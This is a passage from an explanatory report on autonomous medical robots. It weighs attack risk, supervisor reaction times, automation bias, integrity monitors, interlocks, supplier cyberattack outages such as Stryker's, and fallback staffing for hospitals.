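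A clinician might not have prevented the harm. They might see a robot crush a cup but be unable to react in time. They might also miss a small change that does slightly more damage to each patient, because no single procedure would look unusual. Under supervised autonomy, a clinician is also still nearby, though possibly overseeing several robots.

Both conclusions could be true of the same robot. Autonomy might make successful attacks less likely, but each one might harm more patients. A hospital would need to consider both effects, along with the accidents the robot prevents.

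### A break-even example

As an invented example, suppose a hospital group does 10,000 procedures a year, and greater autonomy cuts the rate of serious accidental harm from 0.5% to 0.4%. The number of patients harmed would fall from 50 to 40 a year.

Now suppose that autonomy also adds some risk of a successful attack. The added yearly probability that would cancel the benefit is:

**patients spared each year ÷ patients harmed by one attack**

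If an attack would harm 200 patients before anyone discovered it, the break-even probability is the 10 patients spared each year ÷ 200, or 5% a year. At that probability, an attack would happen once in 20 years on average, and it would harm as many patients as were spared over the same period. If staff discovered the attack after it had harmed 20 patients, the break-even probability would be 10 ÷ 20, or 50% a year, so the hospital could accept ten times the risk of an attack.

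Autonomy could make attacks less frequent but increase the total harm they cause. Suppose attackers have a 4% chance each year of compromising a remotely controlled robot, and an attack would harm 20 patients. That is an average of 0.8 patients harmed a year. If an independent robot has only a 2% chance of being compromised but an attack would harm 200 patients, the average is 4 a year. Attacks on the independent robot would then harm 3.2 more patients a year, but autonomy would still be worthwhile if it spared 10 patients a year from other kinds of harm.

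A larger fleet doesn't necessarily improve the balance between patients spared and patients harmed. If the group doubled its procedures to 20,000, autonomy would spare 20 patients a year. But a malicious update that reached all the robots and took just as long to discover would harm 400, so the break-even probability would still be 5%.

The calculation treats all serious injuries as equal and assumes at most one attack a year, but its biggest weakness is the figure it uses for the probability of attack.

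### Why the probability of attack is unstable

Engineers can estimate how often a needle misses a vein by counting misses over thousands of draws, because veins do not change in response to the result. Counting past attacks is a less reliable way to predict future ones, since attackers choose when to act and which robots are worth the effort.

McKeon, in *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerabilities Impact Mobile Robot Used in Healthcare*, says that most attackers are financially motivated and have no incentive to harm patients or disrupt hospitals. The claim about harming patients is reasonable and may help explain why the TUG flaws led to no known attack. But the claim about disruption is doubtful, because a criminal demanding a ransom gains leverage by stopping equipment that a hospital needs. Ransom attacks could become more profitable as hospitals come to depend more on robots.

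A robot's risk can also change greatly within a day, even if nothing changes on the ward. When researchers published a way to take over Unitree robots before the company had fixed the flaw, other people no longer needed to discover it. Aethon's update reduced the risk for the TUG.

When a hospital secures one target, such as its robots' video, an attacker may try another, such as the update system or a supplier. Because robots of the same model share software, one successful attack can affect many hospitals at once. Ten years without a known attack at 50 hospitals should not be counted as 500 independent tests of security, because possibly nobody tried to attack any of them.

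For these reasons, a hospital should compare several attack probabilities rather than rely on one estimate. It has more control over how many patients an attack could reach than over how likely an attack is. For example, it could install each update on one robot and check that robot's results before updating the others. In the invented example, if this reduced the number of patients harmed from 200 to 20, autonomy would still have a net benefit as long as it added less than 50 percentage points to the probability of an attack.

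## Whether a supervisor or a monitor can stop harm in time

How many patients a faulty or compromised robot harms depends largely on how soon a person or software stops it. A human supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and take over. Researchers have timed all these steps, but mostly in cars, pharmacies and simulations. The figures give a sense of scale for medical robots, but adding them up would not produce a reliable total.

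### Noticing, understanding, deciding and taking over

People watching closely can notice a problem and respond within about two seconds. In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, participants watched driving scenes and took over when they saw a hazard, such as the car running a red light. Their average reaction times ranged from 0.44 to 2.07 seconds after the first visible sign, though each group had only six people.

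Reactions can be much slower in everyday use. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes how people responded to the errors of a coffee-making robot outside the laboratory. They reacted to almost 98% of the errors, but took 18.8 seconds on average, with very wide variation. In one case the robot dropped a coffee capsule, continued as if it had loaded it, and brewed plain water. These users were not trained supervisors, and a mistake in making coffee is less alarming than one that injures a patient. But a medical robot could also carry on after an error, so a slow reaction might let one mistake lead to several.

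Experts sometimes fail to notice an injury at all. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons reviewed videos of operations in which real injuries had occurred. In one video, about 15% of surgeons with a specialist qualification missed the injury when they watched without AI assistance. About 30% of similarly qualified surgeons missed it when they watched with an AI overlay, although the difference could be due to chance.

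Understanding a problem seems to take longer than reacting to it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises experiments on how early a car should warn its driver. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In another, they were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30 seconds' warning. A driver can grab the wheel before working out what prompted the warning, and a surgeon who hears an alarm could also act before understanding the problem.

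In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly 30 American pharmacists checked photographs of pills that a robot had put into bottles. With AI advice on the screen, they took about five to nine seconds on average to accept or reject each bottle. They were slowest when the AI wrongly told them to reject the right drug. Deciding whether to interrupt an operation is probably harder than comparing two photographs.

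Some supervisors also wait on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in at clear signs of trouble, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while people who knew the robot better gave it more time to solve the problem itself. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck in a corridor, but it could harm a patient during surgery.

Taking over can be the slowest step if the robot is attached to the patient. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) staged cardiac arrests on a manikin in a German hospital's operating rooms. Across 18 simulations, the teams took an average of 12.8 seconds to start detaching the robot and another 30.9 seconds to finish. Chest compressions began after 45.6 seconds on average, and after 106 seconds in the slowest case.

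With practice, the average time to start chest compressions fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 in an unannounced round held three to five months later. The robot's design also mattered, since the teams detached a da Vinci in 21 seconds but needed 41 for Medtronic's Hugo. However, the same staff had taken four minutes or more to detach these robots from real patients in routine operations. They had no reason to hurry there, but a manikin is also easier to work around, so the simulated times may be optimistic.

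Other hospitals have become faster through rehearsal. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that cut emergency detachment from three minutes to 40 seconds. Its drill starts with a set phrase that only the surgeon at the console or the lead anaesthetist may say, so staff know the order is serious.

Average response times can make supervision look safer than it is. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took over from an automated car. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers usually take far longer than the rest, so a warning timed for the average driver would come too late for them. A hospital that planned around its supervisors' average response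 time would have the same problem.

### A tool moving at 10 mm a second

The distance a tool travels before someone stops it is its speed multiplied by the delay. Suppose a tool moves at 10 mm a second and the supervisor reacts in one second, which is fast by the standards above:

**10 mm per second × 1 second = 10 mm**

If a tool moves off its intended path at 10 mm per second, something would have to stop it within a tenth of a second to keep the error within 1 mm. If a supervisor took one second to begin correcting it, the tool could already be 10 mm off its path, ten times the limit. With the average driver's delay of 2.72 seconds, the tool would travel 27 mm.

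Slowing the tool to 1 mm a second would give the supervisor one second to react. But a 50 mm movement would then take 50 seconds instead of five, and the patient might spend much longer under anaesthetic. One compromise could be for the robot to move quickly through open space and slowly near tissue.

The tool's distance from the patient also matters. If the tool is 30 mm from the nearest organ when it starts to go wrong, the supervisor has three seconds to react at the original speed, which might be enough. Once the tool touches tissue, the supervisor has almost no time. A supervisor can therefore do more to prevent harm while the tool is approaching the patient than while it is cutting.

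Supervisors have the most time to catch an error before the robot moves. A surgeon can spend several minutes checking a bone-milling plan before approving it, looking for an error that nobody could correct once the cutter reached that part of the bone. This check works only if the surgeon examines the plan carefully.

### Automation bias among doctors

Having enough time does not help a supervisor who wrongly believes the machine is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias among 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI answers critically.

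The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers offered half the doctors the original suggestions and the other half a version in which they had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Doctors who were offered the original suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap in those cases would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

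A warning beside the advice can reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) offered 72 doctors flawed suggestions in half of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who did not see them, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. No group received error-free advice, so the trial does not show how much automation bias remained.

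Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Supervising a reliable robot could have a similar effect, because supervisors might stop checking its work after hundreds of successful procedures.

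These experiments tested people at desks, not clinicians supervising a moving machine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers wrong suggestions during a live scan. A surgeon can see the tissue as well as the machine's suggestion, which may weaken the bias, but also has less time to think.

The pharmacists' experiment is closer to robot supervision because the pharmacists were checking a robot's work. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle containing the wrong drug, pharmacists who saw only its verdict caught the mistake 76.7% of the time. Those who also saw how uncertain the AI was caught it 83.3% of the time. But each group made only 30 of these decisions, so the difference is two bottles. The experiment gives much firmer evidence that correct advice helps. Pharmacists rejected 81% of wrongly filled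 bottles without AI, and more than 90% when the AI correctly advised rejection.

### One person watching three machines

A phlebotomist may oversee three Aletta blood-draw robots at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that each machine needs help 5% of the time and that their problems are independent. If *p* is the chance that one machine needs help at a given moment, the chance that two or more need it together is:

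**3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%**

In the formula, 3p²(1−p) is the chance that exactly two of the three machines are in trouble at the same time, and p³ is the chance that all three are. The 0.7% figure holds only if the machines fail independently. The table shows an eight-hour shift with and without a shared fault that stops all three machines 1% of the time.

| Machines needing help at once | Independent problems only | With a shared fault 1% of the time |
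|---|---|---|
| None | 412 minutes | 407 minutes |
| One | 65 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Two | 3.4 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Three | Under 4 seconds | 4.9 minutes |

The shared fault hardly changes the first three rows, but it makes the worst situation about 80 times more common. A bad software update, a network failure or an attack could cause such a fault. A laboratory might not see the risk in its records, because months of ordinary shifts would show only the independent problems.

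Even without a shared fault, the supervisor would spend more than an hour of each shift dealing with at least one machine and could not watch the others properly during that time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people who control automated vehicles remotely, discusses the same staffing problem. If one vehicle needs an operator's full attention, the service may need up to one extra operator for each of the others. Operators also lose time when they switch between vehicles because they must understand a new situation.

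One person with three machines therefore has to rely on the robots to signal when they need help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested this approach on a research version of the da Vinci handling soft tissue. The software estimated its own uncertainty so that it could hand control to a person before it failed. If the person decides when to step in instead, they have to watch continuously and accurately predict what the robot will do next.

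Requests for help from the robot reduce the supervisor's workload but do not cover every failure. If an attacker feeds the robot false but believable readings, it may assign high confidence to a wrong conclusion and never request help. A separate integrity monitor is meant to catch this kind of problem.

### What a monitor could detect on the RAVEN II

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported how small a deviation such a monitor could detect on the RAVEN II, the research robot used in the earlier attack experiments. They added simulated tampering to recordings of the real robot working normally. Nobody attacked a moving robot, so the study did not test whether the monitor could prevent harm.

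The monitor examined 227 milliseconds of data at a time. It had learned how the robot's joint positions and motor forces normally change together, and it scored how suspicious each stretch of data looked. The table shows the results when the researchers altered the joint positions the robot reported.

| Change to the reported position | Smallest detectable deviation at the instrument's tip | Detectable at a fixed alarm budget? |
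|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 0.142 mm | No |
| Gradual drift | 1.300 mm | No |
| Random noise | 0.031 mm (root mean square) | No |

In the middle column, "detectable" means that the monitor scored a tampered stretch higher than a normal one at least 90% of the time. By this measure, it could detect sudden jumps and noise well below 1 mm, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the largest acceptable error. A gradual drift could exceed 1 mm before it became detectable.

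A monitor in an operating room needs a threshold for sounding the alarm, not just a ranking of recordings. The threshold must keep false alarms within a set limit, or alarm budget. None of the tested patterns of tampering with the reported positions was detectable at a fixed alarm budget. A few normal stretches can score very high, and a threshold high enough to ignore them may also miss the tampering. The figures in the middle column are therefore a best case rather than an estimate of the protection a patient would receive.

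Using a model based on the recordings, the study also estimated that each of the robot arm's three main joints would take 9 to 26 milliseconds to complete 90% of a sudden movement caused by a false command. A surgeon who reacts in one second would take roughly 40 to 110 times as long, and so would see the result of the command but could not interrupt it.

Some errors build up too slowly for the monitor to detect in a fraction of a second. In one six-hour recording with a 500 g load, the reported position of a joint drifted by 0.8 degrees although nobody had tampered with it, and the fast monitor missed the drift. A second, hourly check could detect a slow change in the reported position once it reached 0.65 mm, but the check needed an extra sensor outside the robot's system.

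An attacker who understood the system could still evade part of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that early detection matters most for robots that work alone, but their evidence is weakest for those robots because all the recordings came from a robot under a surgeon's control.

### Sixteen false alarms an hour

The monitor makes a decision every 227 milliseconds, or about 15,850 an hour, so even a tiny false-alarm rate would produce frequent false alarms. If 0.1% of decisions were false alarms, the operating team would hear about 16 an hour, or one every four minutes. Limiting them to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.006%.

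Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove some false alarms but delay the monitor's response. Three stretches of data last about 0.7 seconds, during which a tool moving at 10 mm a second travels 7 mm.

Frequent false alarms may also teach staff to ignore real ones. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) measured the trust of 50 pharmacists after each decision. When the AI challenged a correct decision, trust fell by about two points more, on a 100-point scale, than when the pharmacist had seen the same wrong advice from the start. The difference is small for one false alarm, but 16 an hour could lead a surgical team to ignore the alarms.

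### Interlocks and safe states

An interlock blocks or stops an action automatically when a required condition is not met. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when someone opens the door. In a robot, an interlock might engage the brakes if an instrument moves too fast, without waiting for a surgeon to notice. The joint limit that stopped one of the robot arms in the rabbit experiments worked this way.

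Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a surgeon controls the robot, a monitor might gain a few tens of milliseconds, which is too short for a person to use but could be enough for an automatic interlock. The interlock would have to act on the motors directly, because a message on a screen would add the surgeon's reaction time to the delay.

Once an interlock is triggered, the robot needs to enter a safe state, the condition that does the patient the least harm. For many machines that means stopping, but for a medical robot it depends on what the instrument is doing at that moment.

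A robot drawing blood can stop safely during most of the procedure. Before the needle enters the skin, the robot can simply halt. After that, it can withdraw the needle, as the Aletta in effect does when its needle detaches because the patient has moved too much. A false alarm would usually leave the patient with a bruise and need a second attempt, so designers can make the interlock sensitive, and a supervisor who is busy with another machine can take a minute to arrive.

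A robot halfway through cutting a blood vessel has no safe way to stop. If it freezes, the vessel may keep bleeding. If it opens its jaws and withdraws, it may release the only pressure on the wound or tear the vessel further. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* reports that surgeons said they must respond to bleeding within seconds. One described moving straight to the bleeding point and holding it with the robot, which would be impossible if an interlock had locked the arms. In the German simulations, detaching the robot took about half a minute after the team decided to do it.

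The least harmful response might be to keep the jaws closed while a surgeon takes over, or to finish placing a clip before stopping. Either could be wrong in another situation. For example, if the software has mistaken one vessel for another, finishing the step would make the injury worse. Designers therefore cannot choose one safe state for a whole operation, and the robot has to identify which step it has reached. In the rabbit study, the software for identifying the phase of the operation from live video was usually wrong.

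Checks before an irreversible step avoid much of this difficulty. A robot removing a gallbladder could pause before each cut until it had confirmed that the clips were in place and a surgeon was ready. Stopping at that point would only delay the operation. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies the anatomy around the gallbladder, warns that an accurate alert may be useless if it arrives after a dangerous movement has begun.

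Operations can tolerate long pauses at the right moments. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), the report on the gallbladder operations on live pigs, records five pauses of more than three minutes across two operations, while the team recalibrated or repositioned the robots. The team had also decided in advance to abandon the robotic procedure if the animal became unstable, if the surgeon could not see or reach the tissue safely, or if the robot could not finish. Such rules save time in an emergency because the team has already decided when to stop.

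Attackers can also exploit sensitive interlocks by triggering a stop on purpose, as the 2015 experiments on the RAVEN II showed. A forced stop would be a nuisance during a robotic blood draw, but it could be as dangerous as a false movement if the robot were in the middle of cutting a vessel.

### Real and nominal supervision

Supervision is real when the supervisor can change the outcome. This is the idea behind meaningful human control, which requires the supervisor to have enough information, time and authority. If any of these is missing, the supervision exists in name only, even if a qualified person is in the room and listed in the hospital's paperwork.

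Tests of two automated cars show how human supervision can be merely nominal. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that when the cars reached the limits of their steering systems, the warning to take over came only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane. The average driver needs 2.72 seconds to take over, so a driver who relied on the warning had no realistic chance of doing so in time.

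A supervisor can have real control over one part of a procedure but only nominal control over another. In the rabbit experiments, the surgeon had real control over the operation as a whole, but only an automatic limit could have stopped a sudden jump of the robot's arm.

The phlebotomist effectively supervises the Aletta before and after the draw, but mostly in name only while the needle is in the arm. During that time, the patient depends on the robot's automatic stop. This can be acceptable if the stop works reliably, but a phlebotomist's presence is not evidence that it does.

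If one person supervises three robots and a shared fault affects all of them, at least two are left without effective supervision. Each robot then needs a safe state in which it can wait without harming its patient. Otherwise, the hospital needs enough people to attend to every robot at once.

A surgeon's approval of a cutting plan can also be a formality. Surgeons can catch an error in the plan by comparing it with the original scans, but one who has approved 200 good plans in a row and sees only the robot's own summary probably won't.

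Hospitals can test their supervision by staging faults without warning and measuring how long staff take to make the patient safe. They should compare the slowest responses, not the average, with the time before the fault would harm a patient. If a fault during a step could harm the patient within half a second, no amount of training will make a human supervisor fast enough. Naming a supervisor for that step might determine who is blamed, but it would not protect the patient. The robot needs an interlock that puts it in a suitable safe state, or a surgeon should perform the step.

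## What happens when robots, networks or suppliers fail

Stopping a robot in time protects the patient, but someone still has to finish the treatment. That depends on the fallback, meaning the people, skills and equipment to do the task without the robot. The same fallback matters when the robot works but the network is down or the supplier can't deliver a part.

Outages matter as much as hijacking in deciding how much a robot should do. Hijacking a surgical robot can injure the patient on the table, while an outage may delay care for everyone waiting for that kind of robot. The number of patients affected by an outage grows as hospitals use robots for more of their work. An outage is also easier to cause than a hijacking, because the attacker doesn't need to know how the robot moves.

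An outage can also stop a robot that a clinician controls, because a surgeon cannot operate through a console that is switched off. But an assistant robot needs a trained surgeon nearby, who could take over. A hospital that used independent robots to reduce staffing might have nobody to do so.

### The Stryker attack of March 2026

The American company Stryker makes the Mako joint-replacement robot, implants, hospital beds and defibrillators. On 11 March 2026 an intruder used Microsoft Intune, an ordinary tool for managing company devices, to wipe Stryker's internal systems. In a letter to customers, Stryker (2026) said the attack had disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. Its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later put the number of laptops at 40,000, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

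Lyngaas reports in *Pro-Iran hackers claim cyberattack on major US medical device maker* that a pro-Iranian group called Handala claimed responsibility for the attack on Stryker and described it as retaliation for a missile strike on a school in Iran. Stryker said it was not a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment. Even if most attackers want money and have no reason to disrupt hospitals, that offers little reassurance against a group that wants disruption.

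The robots kept working. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) described the Mako as "not a connected device" and said it was safe to use. Staff could plan total and partial knee replacements on the robot itself, and sales representatives could bring in a plan on a disc. Stryker also said that it encrypted the data on its flash drives and that an automatic check would display an error if the uploaded plan did not match the expected one. Unit 42, a Palo Alto Networks security team that helped investigate, found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' systems.

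Even so, Stryker acknowledged that shipping delays had forced hospitals to reschedule some patient-specific cases planned for the week of 16 March. The attack had interrupted the company's ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and a hospital cannot replace an implant made for one patient with one from stock.

*Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases*, from Becker's, describes two of the delays, citing Bloomberg. Staff in Boston had already prepared a man for hip surgery when they learned that a Stryker representative could not deliver the bone-graft kit. A girl's operation was postponed because her custom skull implant was stuck abroad. Cyber Daily's *Surgeries delayed as a result of Stryker cyber attack* (2026) reports that CommonSpirit Health, a large American hospital group, rescheduled "a small number" of cases. These accounts do not specify whether any of the delayed operations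 would have used a Mako.

An operation may therefore be unable to go ahead even if the robot is unaffected. Suppose an operation needs a robot, a plan, an implant, a kit of instruments and a company representative, and each is available on 99% of days. If they fail independently, all five are available on about 95% of days (0.99⁵). In this case the failures were not independent, because the same company supplied most of the five. Even carrying plans by hand depended on Stryker's representatives, and Lobo said some of them had been unable to get into hospitals.

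### Disconnecting from a supplier

Hospitals had to decide whether to disconnect Stryker's equipment before anyone knew how far the intruder had gone. Some restricted their connections to the company as a precaution. One health security executive complained to Lyngaas that Stryker had called the attack "contained" without explaining what that meant.

Precautions can also cause outages. On the day of the attack, Maryland's emergency medical agency told hospitals that Lifenet, the Stryker system ambulance crews use to send heart tracings, was not working in most of the state. Stryker later said that Lifenet had worked throughout, but that some crews had paused it. Paramedics without Lifenet could still describe the tracings to the hospital by radio, and the agency reported no effect on patient care.

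Disconnecting was a reasonable choice for hospitals that had such a fallback. Stryker first said there was no sign of malware, but on 23 March it disclosed that the intruder had used a malicious file to hide their activity. The company said the file could not spread, but hospitals could not have known that on 11 March.

British surgeons mostly kept operating after the cyber attack on Stryker. Three days after the attack, Monsell (2026) recommended in *BOA statement regarding Stryker cyber attack* that planned and emergency orthopaedic operations continue. Writing on behalf of the British Orthopaedic Association (BOA) and its specialist societies, he also said he understood that identifiable patient information held by Mako robots was safe.

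The larger problem was stock. NHS England warned in a letter of 18 March, *Stryker Medical* (2026), that Stryker had halted production and that the UK had about two weeks' stock at normal ordering rates. Orders placed between 11 and 16 March were cancelled because Stryker could not process them. NHS Supply Chain, which buys for English hospitals, set up a temporary ordering system with Stryker and its warehouse operator, DHL, whose computers still worked. It gave priority to the most important clinical needs and refused unusually large orders.

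NHS England also told hospitals to check how much they relied on Stryker and to share stock with any that were running low. Hospitals had a little over a day to report their position through a national data collection. A hospital that already had a list of its critical supplies could have answered at once.

Recovery took about a month. On 27 March, about five days before British stock was estimated to run out, *Update regarding Stryker cyber attack* (Monsell, 2026) relayed Stryker's news that production had resumed. Stryker confirmed in a filing on 9 April, 29 days after the attack, that its factories, ordering and distribution were fully working again (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack, no material impact expected*).

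### Intuitive and Boston Scientific

Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, disclosed a smaller breach in the same month. According to Intuitive (2026), an intruder used phishing, a message that tricks someone into giving access, to enter its business network through an employee's account. The intruder obtained customers' contact details and information about employees and the company. Intuitive said that the da Vinci and its lung-biopsy robot, Ion, were unaffected, and that it could still serve customers.

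Intuitive credited the separation of its networks. Its business applications, factories and robots each run on separate infrastructure, and hospitals manage their own networks. Both companies reported that their robots were safe, but only Intuitive reported no disruption to its operations. Separating the factories from the office computers may help explain the difference. However, the two attacks are hard to compare because Intuitive described stolen information, not an attempt to wipe its systems. The account also comes from Intuitive itself, which published it while the investigation was still under way.

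Boston Scientific, which makes heart implants and other devices, had a disruption more like Stryker's. It detected an intrusion on 25 August 2026 and could no longer make products or ship orders. In Boston Scientific's *[Archive] Update on recent cybersecurity incident* (2026), the company said its implants still worked and that doctors could still monitor patients who had enrolled in remote monitoring before the attack.

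New patients were worse off because clinics could not activate the equipment that sends data from a newly implanted device to the doctor. Newly implanted heart monitors could still record abnormal rhythms, but patients had to visit a clinic for staff to retrieve the recordings. The company restored the service on 8 September, two weeks after the attack, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). CNA's *Boston Scientific says unlikely to meet 2026 sales, profit forecast after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company's main distribution centres were by then shipping at or above normal levels.

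The company's updates do not mention robots, but a robot could have the same weakness. If it needed the manufacturer's server to register each patient or approve each new plan, it might be able to finish an operation during an outage but not start the next one. "Works offline" should therefore mean that staff can start a new case offline.

### What ransomware does to patients

The best evidence of harm from hospital outages comes from ransomware attacks. The working paper *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matched a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks.

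For patients already in hospital when an attack began, the risk of dying there rose by 35% to 41%, from about three in 100 to about four. Looking at these patients makes the comparison fairer, because ambulances may take new emergencies elsewhere once an attack starts, which changes who is admitted. But the study is observational, covers only Medicare patients and cannot show which lost system led to a death. Doctors might have been missing test results, medication records or scans.

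The study does not show that robots caused any of these deaths. No publicly confirmed attack has physically injured a patient through a robot. This is some reassurance, but the RAVEN II experiments showed that an attack can look like an ordinary malfunction, so a hospital that only repaired the robot might never discover it. For now, the evidence that patients suffer when hospital systems stop is much stronger than the evidence that they suffer when attackers take control of a robot.

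### Do clinicians lose the skill to take over?

A fallback works only if clinicians can still do the task. Some of the most direct evidence about skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided examinations at four Polish centres from the three months before and the three months after they introduced this software in late 2021. Once it was introduced, doctors used the software for some examinations but not others. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

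Before doctors had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else could have changed over those months, such as their workload or the patients they saw. Even with the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the original unaided rate. If the software helped at all, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

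Colonoscopy software also differs from a robot because it points to something on a screen while the doctor moves the instrument, so the study measured attention more than manual skill. The study also doesn't show whether the loss, if real, would grow or disappear with practice. It is a good reason to check clinicians' unaided performance after a hospital introduces automation, but it doesn't show how quickly a surgeon would lose the ability to operate by hand.

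There seems to be no equivalent study comparing how well surgeons trained mainly on robots and surgeons trained by hand perform open surgery, which is done through a large incision. Beane (2019), in *Shadow Learning*, studied the related problem of how trainees learn robotic surgery at American teaching hospitals. Open surgery requires a trainee's hands at the table, but a surgeon at a robotic console can do most of the work alone, so many trainees spent their time watching. The study did not test manual skill, but it shows how equipment can reduce trainees' practice.

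Surgeons sometimes have to switch to open surgery even when their robots work. In a randomised trial of rectal cancer surgery, *Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery* (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017), this happened in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of conventional keyhole operations, a difference that could be due to chance. At the robotic rate, a surgeon who did 100 such operations a year would practise open surgery about eight times, probably in some of the hardest cases. A surgeon with easier cases might hardly practise it at all.

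### Separated networks and offline operation

A hospital can follow Intuitive's example by keeping its robots on a different network from its office computers. Ransomware that arrived in a receptionist's email would then be less likely to reach the operating rooms. But separate networks do not protect the supply of implants.

A device that can operate offline keeps working when the network fails, but it may lose some functions. Stryker's SurgiCount and Triton devices, which track surgical sponges and blood loss, work for up to 30 days without Wi-Fi, but during that time they cannot send real-time notifications or connect to patients' electronic records. Before buying a robot, a hospital should find out which functions stop working offline and how long staff could manage without them. The simplest test is to disconnect the robot from the network and perform a complete procedure on a model.

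For products with a single supplier, the hospital also needs some stock, or an alternative that its surgeons know how to use. Extra stock is little help to a patient who needs a custom implant, but staff could at least confirm that every part has arrived before they prepare the patient. That check would have spared the man in Boston a wasted preparation.

### Manual conversion and drills

Manual conversion means finishing the procedure without the robot. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues examined 10,624 reports sent to the FDA between 2000 and 2013 (*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, 2016). Surgeons converted to another method in 7.3% of the reported events, and staff restarted the robot in 3.1%. These are shares of reported events, not of all operations, and hospitals do not report every problem. But they show that surgeons regularly converted when problems occurred, so the hospital should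 plan for conversion before every operation.

The plan has to include equipment as well as skill. If a bone-cutting robot fails, a surgeon can often use conventional cutting guides, but only if the hospital has a sterile set that fits the chosen implant. If a robot fails during abdominal surgery, the team needs open-surgery instruments in the room. A patient should also know beforehand that the operation might end with a larger incision.

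Drills show whether the plan works. The emergency detachment drills described earlier last only minutes, but an attack like the one on Stryker can disrupt care for weeks, so a hospital could also rehearse a whole shift without its delivery robots or a day without its planning software. Staff should practise losing several systems at once, since a network failure could disable the robots, electronic records and internal phones. The German teams stayed fast for months after practising detachment, so a few rehearsals a year could be enough for that task.

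### Minimum staffing

The number of people a hospital needs in reserve depends on how many patients cannot wait. As an invented example, suppose a clinic draws blood from 30 patients an hour with three robots and one supervising phlebotomist. By hand, a phlebotomist can manage 10 patients an hour. If all three robots stop:

**patients delayed = (patients per hour − phlebotomists × draws per hour) × hours of outage**

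The table shows the effect of a four-hour outage on the 120 patients who would arrive.

| Phlebotomists on duty | Patients served by hand | Patients delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 |

Three phlebotomists would prevent every delay, but the robots would then not reduce the number of staff the clinic needs. If only eight of the 30 patients each hour are urgent, one phlebotomist can serve those eight and the other 22 can return another day. That might be acceptable in an outpatient clinic, but not in an emergency department, where most patients need their results quickly.

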